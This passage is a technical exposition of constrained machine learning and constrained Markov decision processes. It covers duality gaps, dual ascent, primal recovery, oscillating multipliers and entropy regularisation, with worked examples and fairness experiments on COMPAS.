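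Suppose that M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 1. The dual value is then within 0.06 of the true constrained optimum, and the expected constraint loss exceeds its limit by at most 0.02. More data reduces ζ and therefore both errors, but the 0.02 of the value error that comes from ν remains. For large networks, ζ is the same uniform error that was vacuous in the earlier calculations, and the dual method does not reduce it.

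The theorem would be of little use if Δ could grow without limit. A strengthened Slater condition prevents this. It requires one network to satisfy every true constraint with a margin of Mν + ξ, and one to satisfy every sampled constraint with a margin of ξ. Take the second network. If all losses lie between 0 and B, its sampled Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is at most B − ξ times their sum. The dual optimum can't exceed this, and it can't be negative either, because setting all multipliers to zero already gives a value of at least 0. Hence

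sum of the multipliers ≤ B/ξ,

and the same argument covers the other two dual problems.

In the two-arm problem, where the objective loss is 1 minus the reward and the margin is 0.5, the bound is 2 and the true multiplier is 1. With a margin of 0.05, the bound rises to 20 and the guaranteed value error in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.63. That guarantee is nearly useless for losses between 0 and 1. Rahimi and colleagues add that the margin depends on the unknown distributions. A sample size calculated from it can't hold for every distribution, even though the definitions of PACC and near-PACC learning are written as if it could.

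### Which minimiser is near-feasible

The first inequality in Theorem 1 concerns the number D̂, not the performance of any network. The second guarantees only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is near-feasible, and training may find a different one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained network is near-optimal or near-feasible.

In the two-arm problem, all policies tie at the optimal multiplier, so training could return "always A", which breaks the limit. It could also return "always B", which satisfies the theorem's second line but has a reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

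With more than one constraint, even the existence of a near-feasible minimiser is in doubt. The published proof argues by contradiction: if every minimiser broke a limit, the multipliers would not be optimal. This works for one constraint, because raising its multiplier would then increase the dual value. With two constraints, the violations of different networks can cancel out. Suppose there are just three models and both harms have a limit of 3:

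| Model | Objective loss | First harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At multipliers of 0.1 and 0.1, the Lagrangian is 0 for U, 0 for V and 0.4 for W, so U and V are the minimisers. These multipliers are optimal because the Lagrangian is always λ₁ − λ₂ for U and λ₂ − λ₁ for V, so its minimum can never be above the 0 reached here. U and V each exceed one limit by 1. Only their average, with harms of 3 and 3, satisfies both limits.

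The example meets the theorem's assumptions if each model's two outputs are its two harms and the objective loss is 1 minus a sixth of their sum, or 0 if that is negative. All losses are then convex, M is 1, ν is about 2.4 and W has a margin of 3. Because there is no sampling error, the theorem would imply that some minimiser at these multipliers exceeds neither limit, but no such minimiser exists. The bound on the value still holds, although it is very loose because ν is so large.

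Rahimi and colleagues state that, without convexity, optimal multipliers determine only an average of several models' constraint losses, not the losses of the single model a developer gets. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives further conditions under which every minimiser nearly satisfies the constraints. *AL-CoLe* (2025) adds a penalty term to the Lagrangian.

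### Dual ascent

Chamon and colleagues solve the empirical dual problem with an algorithm known as dual ascent:

1. Set every multiplier to 0.
2. Train the network until its Lagrangian is within ρ of the lowest value that any parameters could reach.
3. Measure by how much each sample average exceeds its limit.
4. Add η times this excess to the corresponding multiplier, or set the multiplier to 0 if the result would be negative.
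5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Here η is the step size. Step 4 is sound because the dual function, the minimum of L̂ for given multipliers, is concave for any network, so an uphill search can't get stuck on a lower peak. The excesses measured in step 3 give the uphill direction, with an error of at most ρ.

All the remaining difficulty is in step 2, which assumes a near-global minimiser at every round. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, and a developer normally can't tell how far the result is from the global minimum. Since no loss is negative, the Lagrangian can't fall below minus the sum of each multiplier times its limit. This gives a guaranteed upper bound on ρ, but the bound is small only if the network brings all the weighted losses close to zero. Chamon and colleagues, like Chamon and Ribeiro before them, rely instead on evidence that gradient descent often finds good solutions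 for deep networks. That evidence comes from ordinary training, whereas the theorem requires a small ρ for every set of multipliers the algorithm visits.

The number of rounds, T, is another obstacle. Suppose there is one constraint, losses lie between 0 and 1, ζ = 0.02, Mν = 0.01 and the optimal multiplier is 1. The convergence theorem then requires a step size of at most 0.04 and gives T = 1,251. Taken literally, this means the developer would have to train the network to near-optimality up to 1,251 times.

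In practice, developers train briefly, update the multipliers and continue from the same parameters. Both papers acknowledge that their convergence guarantees no longer hold for this shortcut, but both use it in their experiments, updating the multipliers once per pass through the data. In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier while limiting its loss on images that an attacker had slightly altered. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The classifier was more accurate on unaltered images than one trained only on altered images, and considerably more robust than one trained in the ordinary way. However, training could take two to five times as many passes as the usual defense against such attacks.

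Error rates need another adjustment because gradient descent can't use a loss that jumps at a cut-off. Chamon and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve σ during step 2. If no relevant score lies within a distance τ of the cut-off, this adds at most 2Λ(1 − σ(τ)) to ρ, where Λ is now the sum of the current multipliers. With the curve from their fairness experiment and τ = 0.25, this bound is about 0.24 per unit of Λ, so the assumption of a small ρ can fail even if training on the smoothed loss is perfect.

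### What the convergence theorem covers

In 2020 Chamon and Ribeiro called this algorithm a "near-PACC learner" and proved a convergence theorem for it, at that time only for convex losses. They stressed that the theorem applies to the algorithm's "deterministic outputs", unlike results on fairness that cover a network drawn at random from all those saved during training. A reader could easily conclude that the final network is near-optimal and near-feasible.

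The quantity in the theorem is L̂(θ, λ), the Lagrangian of the final network at the final multipliers. It is deterministic, but it adds up the objective and the weighted violations, so a low objective can hide a violation in the same way as with a fixed penalty. Chamon and colleagues extended the theorem to non-convex losses and bounded the difference between this number and P* by

ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

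The later paper adds a clear warning that its theorem bounds only the value and does not state that the final network is "near-optimal or even approximately feasible". It calls the missing step primal recovery and describes it as a fundamental limitation of duality in general. It also offers a guarantee for a network drawn at random from the saved ones.

The two-arm problem shows that a policy can be bad even when its Lagrangian value is close to the optimum. If the multiplier hovers around 1, the algorithm may stop at λ = 0.95 with p = 1, which breaks the limit, or at λ = 1.05 with p = 0, which earns no reward. With the objective loss again equal to 1 minus the reward, the Lagrangian is 0.475 in both cases, only 0.025 below the true optimum of 0.5.

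Even the bound on the value is not guaranteed to hold in the last round. The proof shows that the algorithm reaches the stated accuracy at some point within the calculated number of rounds, but with a fixed step size the multipliers can then move away again.

The final network may still do well. Chamon and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They required that the predicted reoffending rate for each racial group be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. Without constraints, the classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants in the test set, compared with 38.4% of all defendants. With constraints, the rate for African-American defendants was 1.5 points above the cross-race average, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. This is a large improvement, though it still appears to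 miss the limit slightly. No theorem covers the network they tested, so the evidence for the improvement is the test result.

### Equality constraints

Some requirements set an exact target. Demographic parity, for example, requires the rate of positive decisions in each group to equal the overall rate. An equality can be written as two inequalities, "at most" and "at least", but no model can satisfy both with a margin, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem above doesn't apply. Allowing a small tolerance on each side makes a margin possible, but the developer has to choose the tolerance, and its effect on the solution is hard to predict.

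*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to equality constraints. The algorithm is almost the same, but the multiplier of an equality constraint can be negative because a group's rate can be too low as well as too high. The assumptions are stronger in several ways.

Slater's condition becomes the requirement that some network can still meet the constraint targets after any small shift in them, up or down and in any combination. This must hold for both the sample averages and the true expectations.

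The step from functions to networks also needs a new argument. For an inequality, one can tighten the limit so that the approximating network stays on the right side. An exact target has no right side, so a network close to the ideal function will usually miss it slightly. Barthakur and Chamon therefore measure how far one would have to move the parameters to get from an almost feasible network to a feasible one. They call the largest such distance R(ν). Their bound on the value error is

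(1 + Λ)Lν + L·L_θ·R(ν) + (1 + Δ̂)ζ,

where L plays the role of M, L_θ is the largest rate at which the network's output changes with its parameters, Λ is the sum of the absolute multipliers in the function problem and Δ̂ is the larger such sum in the exact and sampled dual problems for networks. The middle term is new. It can be large even for a small ν if a slight relaxation of the targets admits networks that are far from every feasible one. In one respect the assumptions are weaker than in 2023: the network class has to approximate only one optimal function instead of all of them.

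Unlike the 2023 theorem, the result covers only the value, not feasibility. For the algorithm, Barthakur and Chamon bound the Lagrangian's average over all rounds, and they note that this does not show how feasible or how good any individual network is.

Their experiments replace the near-global minimiser with a single gradient step per round. On COMPAS, over ten random splits of the data, requiring exact parity gave the smallest differences between groups. A tolerance of 0.0001 did about as well, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. They also prescribed a fixed rate of positive predictions for every group. A rate of 50% gave the same test accuracy as parity, but rates of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

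A third experiment used a network to solve an equation for a wave carried along by a flow, with the equation and the starting and boundary values as constraints. For the slower of two flows, the average error was 0.62%, compared with 2.46% for a network trained with fixed penalties. For the faster flow, the average errors were 30.7% and 56.0%, respectively, but both had a standard deviation of about 25 points over only five runs, so the advantage there is uncertain.

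Barthakur and Chamon trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and required zero expected loss on each of the 100 classes. Its accuracy on new images was 75.2%, slightly below the 76.1% from ordinary training. Classes with large multipliers tended to have many errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.89. This pattern could not have been found from the training errors, because the network fit the training images almost perfectly.

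## Why constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap

The duality gap of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is zero under weaker conditions than those for supervised learning, provided that the agent may use any stochastic policy. In supervised learning, strong duality required either convex losses or a way to splice two functions together across regions of inputs. The weaker conditions are enough for a CMDP even though each action changes which states the agent will meet later, which makes sequential decisions look harder.

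Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write the problem as

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every constraint i,

where Vᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] is the return of policy π under the reward rᵢ. Their main theorem has two conditions: the rewards are bounded, and Slater's condition holds. The best value of the constrained problem then equals the value of its dual. States and actions may be continuous, and a policy may assign any probability distribution over actions to each state.

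### Averaging two policies

Returns are not concave in the policy, so the theorem is not obvious. A small example illustrates this, using states from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). An agent starts in state L. At each step it either stays there or moves to state R, which it can never leave. A policy is the probability q of moving. Each step in R brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while steps in L bring neither. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected discounted cost may be at most 4.5.

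An agent that never moves has a cost of 0. One that moves at once has a cost of 9, because it avoids the cost only on the first step, which has weight 1 out of a total of 10. The limit is 4.5, halfway between the two. A policy that moves with probability q at each step has a cost of 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q). At q = 1/2 this is 8.18, almost twice the limit, because the agent soon leaves L and can't go back.

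If the steps in L gave the reward instead, the return would be 10 for q = 0, 1 for q = 1 and 1.82 for q = 1/2, where a concave function would be at least 5.5. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct a CMDP whose feasible set is also nonconvex in the policy parameters.

The way out is to average something other than action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

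ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In the example they are as follows.

| Policy | Staying in L | Moving from L to R | Staying in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| q = 1 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Average of the two rows above | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| q = 1/2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| q = 1/11 | 50% | 5% | 45% |

The averaged occupancy measure puts 55% of its weight on L, including 5% on moving out of L, so the matching policy moves with probability 5/55, or 1/11. This policy has a cost of exactly 4.5 and is optimal. On average, it divides its time in the same way as an agent that tosses a coin once at the start and then either moves immediately or never moves.

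### The proof

Paternain and colleagues' proof generalises this trick. First, every return is linear in the occupancy measure:

(1 − γ)Vᵢ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and becomes an integral if they are continuous. To get this formula one has to exchange an infinite sum over time with an expectation, and bounded rewards make that legitimate.

Next, the set of occupancy measures is convex. With finitely many states and actions this follows from the Bellman flow equations. For every state s,

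Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum covers all state-action pairs from which the agent could arrive. In words, the time spent in a state equals the time due to starting there plus the discounted inflow. In the averaged row of the table, the share for R is 0.9 × (5% + 45%) = 45%, as it should be.

These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Each non-negative solution also belongs to an actual policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability

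π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b),

and does anything at all in states that ρ never visits. Once the policy is fixed, the flow equations have only one solution because γ is below 1, so the policy's true occupancy measure must be ρ. The same recipe turns a policy with memory, or one that begins with a coin toss, into a memoryless policy with the same returns. For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues take convexity from a 1988 theorem by the control theorist Vivek Borkar.

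The third step is to show that P(ξ), the best achievable V₀ when each requirement cᵢ rises by ξᵢ, is concave. For any two sets of requirements, a weighted average of the best policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's returns are averages of the original returns with the same weights, so it meets the averaged requirements and its V₀ is the average of the two best values. The best policy for the averaged requirements does at least as well, so P is concave. In the example, the best reward equals the cost limit for limits between 0 and 9 and stays at 9 for looser ones, which is a concave function of the limit.

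Strong duality now follows from the same straight-line argument as in supervised learning. Because P is concave, some straight line (or plane, with several constraints) touches it at ξ = 0 and lies above it everywhere else:

P(ξ) ≤ P(0) − Σ λᵢξᵢ.

The slopes λᵢ can't be negative, since raising a requirement never improves the best value, and Slater's condition keeps them finite. Now take any policy π and let ξᵢ be the amount by which it exceeds requirement i, so that ξᵢ = Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ. Its objective is at most P(ξ), hence

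V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ(Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ) ≤ P(0).

The left side is the Lagrangian, so when the multipliers are these slopes, no policy can give it a value above the constrained optimum P(0). The dual bound is also never below P(0), so the two are equal.

Unlike the supervised argument, this one makes no assumption about how finely the distribution of states divides. The agent's own randomness does the mixing.

### Older versions of the theorem

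The 2019 theorem was already known for finite CMDPs. Ding and colleagues call its proof standard and cite Altman's 1999 book alongside Paternain and colleagues. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman had earlier paired the linear program over occupancy measures with a dual linear program and shown that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between them. The result covers countably many states and total expected costs, with discounted costs as a special case. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) traces the modern convex approach to Borkar. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still uses the linear-programming proof, restating it for agents that see only part of the state.

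In the finite case the gap is zero even without Slater's condition, because strong duality holds for any feasible linear program, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out. Slater's condition keeps the multipliers bounded, as in supervised learning. If the cost limit in the example were 0, no policy would satisfy the constraint with any margin. The gap would still be zero, but every multiplier from 1 upwards would be optimal. Ding and colleagues bound the multiplier by the difference between the best constrained return and the return of a policy with a margin, divided by that margin. At the original limit of 4.5, the bound is 4.5/4.5 = 1, which equals the true multiplier.

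For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, solving the linear program directly is the better method. The solver returns an optimal occupancy measure, and dividing it by the time spent in each state gives a feasible, optimal policy. But the program has one variable for every state-action pair, which rules it out for most problems that call for a neural network. The theorem matters in practice because the dual problem has only one variable per constraint, and for fixed multipliers, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ, so developers can use the algorithms they already have.

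### Equal values, different policies

When the gap is zero, the constrained problem, its dual and the problem with fixed weights are equivalent in their values but not in their solutions. Paternain and colleagues concluded that the three were "essentially equivalent", but two years later Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the same four researchers, wrote that the constrained and weighted problems are "not equivalent representations of the same problem".

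The two-state example has the same tie as the two-arm problem, because the Lagrangian is 4.5 for every policy at the optimal multiplier of 1. All policies also tie in the two-region problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The simplest form of that problem adds a hub, where the agent should spend as much time as the two requirements allow. At the optimal multipliers, which are both 1, every state contributes the same amount to the Lagrangian, so an agent that stays in one region forever achieves the same Lagrangian value as any other.

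They also give a reason to expect such ties often. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, and so does the Lagrangian at any multipliers. If a CMDP has only randomised solutions, then at least one policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers doesn't solve the CMDP. The blog post makes the same argument and calls finding the best multiplier and then maximising the Lagrangian "seriously flawed". Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, place CMDPs in a larger class of problems whose goals are convex functions of the occupancy measure, and conclude that no fixed reward function over states and actions can express them.

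The theorem guarantees that every optimal policy is among the maximisers of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, so if there is only one maximiser, it must be the solution. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, make the maximiser unique by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective.

### Dual descent and the two bridges

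Paternain and colleagues also proposed dual descent, which is dual ascent adapted to maximising rewards. In each round, a reinforcement-learning method has to find a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the maximum. Early in the paper they promise that this "yields a locally optimal, feasible solution". The convergence theorem is weaker. Let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian at multipliers λ. For any chosen accuracy ε, and with all stochastic policies available, the algorithm takes at most ‖λ₀ − λ*‖²/(2ηε) rounds to reach multipliers with

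P* ≤ d(λ) ≤ P* + ηB/2 + δ + ε,

where P* is the constrained optimum, λ₀ the starting multipliers, λ* the optimal ones, η the step size and B a bound on the squared size of the constraint violations and slacks. If a network represents the policy, the lower bound falls by an approximation error. Nothing in the theorem limits the constraint violation of the policy.

In the two-state example, the policy never converges, even if each round finds an exact maximiser. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.01, the multiplier rises to 0.99 in 22 updates and then alternates indefinitely between 0.99 and 1.035. From then on, the dual value stays within 0.16 of the optimum of 4.5, but the policy switches between a cost of 9 and a cost of 0. A smaller step size would eventually keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy would still switch unless λ landed exactly on 1.

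Ding and colleagues object to assuming a small δ, which is as hard to guarantee for a neural network here as in supervised learning. In a small, known environment, dynamic programming can maximise the Lagrangian exactly.

Paternain and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent must cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The shortest route uses a bridge they label unsafe, and taking the safe bridge requires a detour. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step outside it. The constraint requires the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability.

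One version of the experiment maximised the Lagrangian exactly with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and the duality gap nearly vanished. The other version took a single gradient step per round, so the gap shrank more slowly and, according to the theory, should only reach a neighbourhood of zero. The agent ended up on the safe bridge in both versions. Making the policy coarser, by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share one rule, widened the gap. With the coarsest grouping, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

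The experiment supports the theorem about values, but it is weak evidence that dual descent produces feasible policies, because the 99% requirement makes unsafe policies rare during training. If there is no discounting and each round finds an exact maximiser, the policy in each round takes either the safe route or the unsafe bridge. A round on the unsafe bridge exceeds the 1% limit by 99 percentage points and raises the multiplier sharply, while a round on the safe route is one point under the limit and lowers the multiplier slightly. The agent therefore uses the unsafe bridge in only about one round in a hundred, so stopping training at an arbitrary moment will almost always give a safe policy. If the limit were 50%, about half of all rounds would end with a policy that always takes the unsafe bridge.

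### Where the argument stops working

This argument requires that any average of occupancy measures be the occupancy measure of some permitted policy. That fails for deterministic policies, as in the earlier example where the decision-maker had to commit to one arm. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes this problem, then proves a zero gap for certain continuous problems with a different argument. Neural networks also represent only some policies, so the requirement may fail for them too.

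The returns must also share a discount factor. If the objective uses 0.9 and a constraint uses 0.5, each policy has two occupancy measures, one for each discount factor. A policy that averages two other policies' occupancy measures under one discount factor generally doesn't average them under the other. According to the blog post, Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that with many different discount factors, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

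Whether a policy is feasible depends on the starting distribution, through μ. In the original version of the blog's example, only the first step counts, and the total for the constraint has to be at least 0. Moving from L to R contributes −1, staying in L contributes 0, and starting in R contributes 1. If the agent starts in L two thirds of the time, it can move to R in half of those cases, because the starts in R offset the moves. If it always starts in L, the same policy has a total of −0.5 and is infeasible. An unconstrained problem has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a CMDP may have no such policy.

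The argument also fails when a policy must satisfy its constraints under several possible transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. In the home state, the agent can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always returns after one step away. The objective is the discounted time at home, and the constraint requires some discounted time away. Each is evaluated at its own worst-case success probability, which is 0.75 for the objective and 0.25 for the constraint, so no single occupancy measure determines both returns.

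Ma and colleagues report a duality gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, but no policy can meet that requirement. With their discount factor of 0.5, the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. Their counterexample is still valid, because for a requirement of 0.1 their formulas give a true optimum of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755, a small gap even though Slater's condition holds.

The duality gap disappears again if the agent may choose its policy at random before each episode. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove strong duality for this setting if the value of a random choice is defined as the average of the individual policies' worst-case values. In Ma and colleagues' example, the best random choice is "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 and "never try" with probability 0.55. Its average value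 is 1.755, the same as the dual value, and its average time away is exactly 0.1, although the agent never leaves home in 55% of episodes.

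## Average policies and final policies

In the two-state CMDP, dual descent kept the multiplier close to its optimal value while the policy continued to switch between costs of 9 and 0. The two-arm problem oscillates in the same way, with simpler numbers. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.9, the step size is 0.4, and the algorithm finds an exact maximiser of the Lagrangian in each round.

| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Change in λ |
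|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | always A | 1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | always B | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | always A | 1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | always B | 0 | −0.2 |

The pattern repeats indefinitely. Over any even number of rounds, the average cost and the average reward are both 0.5, the same as for the best feasible policy. But every second policy has a cost of 1, twice the limit, and the others have a reward of 0. The dual value is 0.55 in every round, so a developer who monitors it sees a constant value close to the true optimum of 0.5.

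### What to average

Primal recovery means obtaining a usable, feasible model from near-optimal multipliers. Elenter and colleagues point out that in convex problems, a developer can do this by averaging the iterates. In the two-arm example, averaging p = 1 and p = 0 gives the correct policy, p = 0.5.

In a CMDP, the result depends on what the developer averages. In the two-state example, averaging two policies' action probabilities broke the limit, while averaging their occupancy measures gave the optimal policy. But occupancy measures are hard to obtain in a large environment. With neural networks, averaging the parameters can also fail, as it did for the network f(x) = abx. According to Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, describing the average policy compactly, without storing every iterate's parameters, is itself a difficult problem.

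Many theorems therefore cover a mixture policy instead. In a CMDP, the agent has to draw a policy at random once per episode and keep it until the episode ends. If the agent in the two-state example drew again at every step, choosing between never moving and moving immediately, it would move with probability 1/2 each time and exceed the limit. In supervised learning the cases are separate, so a policy can be drawn again for each one.

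### The guarantee for a random draw

Chamon and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for the dual ascent algorithm. If f is drawn uniformly from the networks of all T rounds, then with probability at least 1 − 3(m + 1)δ,

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ + 2C/(ηT) for every constraint i,

E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] ≤ P* + ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

The expectations are taken over both the cases and the draw. C is a constant, and the other symbols mean the same as in the theorem on dual values. Unlike that theorem, this one covers the performance of something a developer could use.

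The first line needs only uniform convergence and Slater's condition, along with near-minimisers of the Lagrangian in each round. It doesn't need convex losses or a rich class of networks, because it follows from simple bookkeeping. Each update adds η times the measured excess to the multiplier, and resetting a negative multiplier to 0 can only leave it higher. If the multiplier starts at 0, its final value is therefore at least η times the total excess, hence

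average excess on the sample ≤ final multiplier / (ηT).

In the earlier example with 1,251 rounds and a step size of 0.04, a final multiplier of 1 would mean an average excess of at most 0.02. The near-minimisers keep the multiplier from growing without limit.

To use this guarantee, the developer would have to store 1,251 networks. Two loan applicants with identical records could also get different decisions, depending on which network was drawn. Elenter and colleagues consider the storage impractical for almost any modern application and add that randomisation makes decisions harder to explain.

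When there are several constraints, a mixture can satisfy all of them even if every network in it violates one, as with models U and V in the earlier three-model example.

### How violations cancel out

Cumulative measures of safety during training can hide the same problem. Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which for a constraint is the total violation over all episodes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) distinguish weak regret, in which slack in episodes below the limit offsets violations in others, from strong regret, which counts only the violations.

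After 1,000 episodes, the two-arm algorithm has a weak regret of 500 × 0.5 − 500 × 0.5 = 0 and a strong regret of 250, which grows by another 250 with every further 1,000 episodes. Müller and colleagues say that all guarantees before their work for efficient primal-dual algorithms, which update the policy and the multipliers together, used weak regret. They object that a vehicle that crashes into a wall can't make up for it by driving too cautiously in the next episode.

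The experiment simulated a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The constraint was deliberately chosen to conflict with the reward, because random constraints in high dimensions rarely do, which makes them easy to satisfy. The standard primal-dual algorithm violated the constraint throughout the run. Changing the step size affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The standard algorithm did better than the paper's own algorithm on weak regret and worse on strong regret, so which algorithm looked safer depended on the measure.

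### Oscillation on COMPAS

Elenter and colleagues found the same behaviour in a two-layer neural network trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. The training constraints required counterfactual fairness, meaning that changing only a defendant's recorded gender or race should on average barely change the predicted probabilities.

Accuracy had settled by about halfway through training, but the constraints had not. From then on, each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of the iterations shown. Moderate rates for single constraints can easily produce such a high combined rate. For example, four constraints that each failed independently 38% of the time would also produce at least one violation 85% of the time.

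These figures count violations but don't measure their size. Elenter and colleagues compared the final network with one drawn at random from the saved networks and found similar accuracy and similar constraint violations. Both were fairer but slightly less accurate than a network trained without constraints. An oscillating algorithm can therefore produce a reasonable final network if the oscillations are small. Elenter and colleagues also varied the richness of the model by compressing its inputs with a fixed random map. The richest version had violations up to ten times smaller than those of the poorest.

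### When every minimiser is near-feasible

Their main theorem gives a reason why richer models might oscillate less. In the two-arm problem, the Lagrangian is flat at the optimal multiplier. When the Lagrangian is shaped like a bowl instead, it has a single lowest point, and any model whose Lagrangian value is close to the minimum must be close to that point.

Elenter and colleagues apply this to the idealised problem over functions, whose solution is feasible. They then compare that solution with any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. Each constraint loss of the network differs from that of the ideal function by at most

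M × [1 + κ₀κ₁(1 + Δ)] × √(2mMν(1 + Λ)/μ).

M is again the largest rate at which a loss can change, m the number of constraints and ν the approximation error. Λ is the sum of the network problem's optimal multipliers, and Δ is the larger of that sum and the corresponding sum for the problem over functions. μ is the minimum curvature of the objective. κ₀ and κ₁ measure how unevenly curved the problem is and how close the constraints are to being redundant, and both are at least 1.

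The square root arises because height near the bottom of the bowl grows with the square of the distance from the lowest point, so a model that is 0.01 too high can be about 0.1 away. This makes the bound on constraint violations much weaker than the bound on the optimal value, which is proportional to the approximation error ν. For example, with one constraint, ν = 0.01, and M, μ, κ₀, κ₁, Λ and Δ all equal to 1, the duality gap is at most about 0.02, but the bound on the constraint violation is 0.6. Reducing that bound to 0.06 would require a class of networks with an approximation error a hundred times smaller.

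The assumptions are also strong:

- All losses must be convex and smooth in the network's outputs, which excludes error rates.
- The objective must have positive curvature everywhere. In the two-arm problem μ is 0, so the bound is infinite.
- Some function must satisfy every constraint with more room than any of the minimisers under study.
- The networks must come within ν of every function in the idealised class.
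- At the ideal solution, the constraints' derivatives must be linearly independent, so that no constraint merely duplicates a combination of others there.

Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners cannot control the last condition, unlike the conditions on the shape of the losses, and that it may not be easy to meet.

They conclude in their introduction that dual ascent yields near-optimal and near-feasible solutions without randomisation. Their convergence result is narrower, covering only the best iterate, the one with the highest dual value so far. Its bound also has an extra term under the square root for the step size and the error ρ of each minimisation. A developer can roughly identify the best iterate during training, because the Lagrangian of a near-minimiser is within ρ of the dual value. The result does not cover the final iterate, which they tested in the experiment.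 They also use true expectations in the analysis, or unbiased estimates of them from fresh data, and leave the error from a fixed training sample to future work.

### Making the solution unique

In a CMDP the objective is linear in the occupancy measure, so the Lagrangian has no curvature of its own. Researchers add some by rewarding randomness. The entropy of a policy measures how random its actions are, and for two arms it is

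H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Adding τH(p) to the Lagrangian gives it a single maximiser for every multiplier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

At λ = 1 this is 0.5, the correct policy. As λ passes 1, the policy changes gradually instead of jumping from A to B. With τ = 0.1 and the same start and step size as before, p is 0.73, 0.52 and 0.50 in the first three rounds, and the policy no longer oscillates.

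But if τ is only 0.01, the policy changes so sharply around λ = 1 that the algorithm again swings between almost always choosing A and almost always choosing B. It settles only if the step size is below 8τ, which here is 0.08. Entropy also moves the policy away from the best reward in most problems, so an accurate answer requires a small τ, which requires small steps and therefore many rounds.

In this calculation the algorithm found the exact maximiser in each round. Algorithms that improve the policy by only one step per round often regularise the multiplier λ by adding (τ/2)λ² to the function they minimise over λ. Each update then shrinks the multiplier slightly before adding the new excess. Lu and colleagues show that this makes the effect of earlier errors fade geometrically instead of accumulating.

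Because of the shrinking, the multiplier can settle only if the policy keeps exceeding the limit by enough to replace what the multiplier loses in each round. For the two arms, this means p = 0.5 + τλ, so the policy settles at about 0.60 with τ = 0.1 and at 0.51 with τ = 0.01. The excess is small, stable and predictable, and training against a tighter limit can remove it. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that, with a suitable tightening, the final policy can satisfy the original constraint exactly and still be near-optimal.

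### How fast the final policy converges

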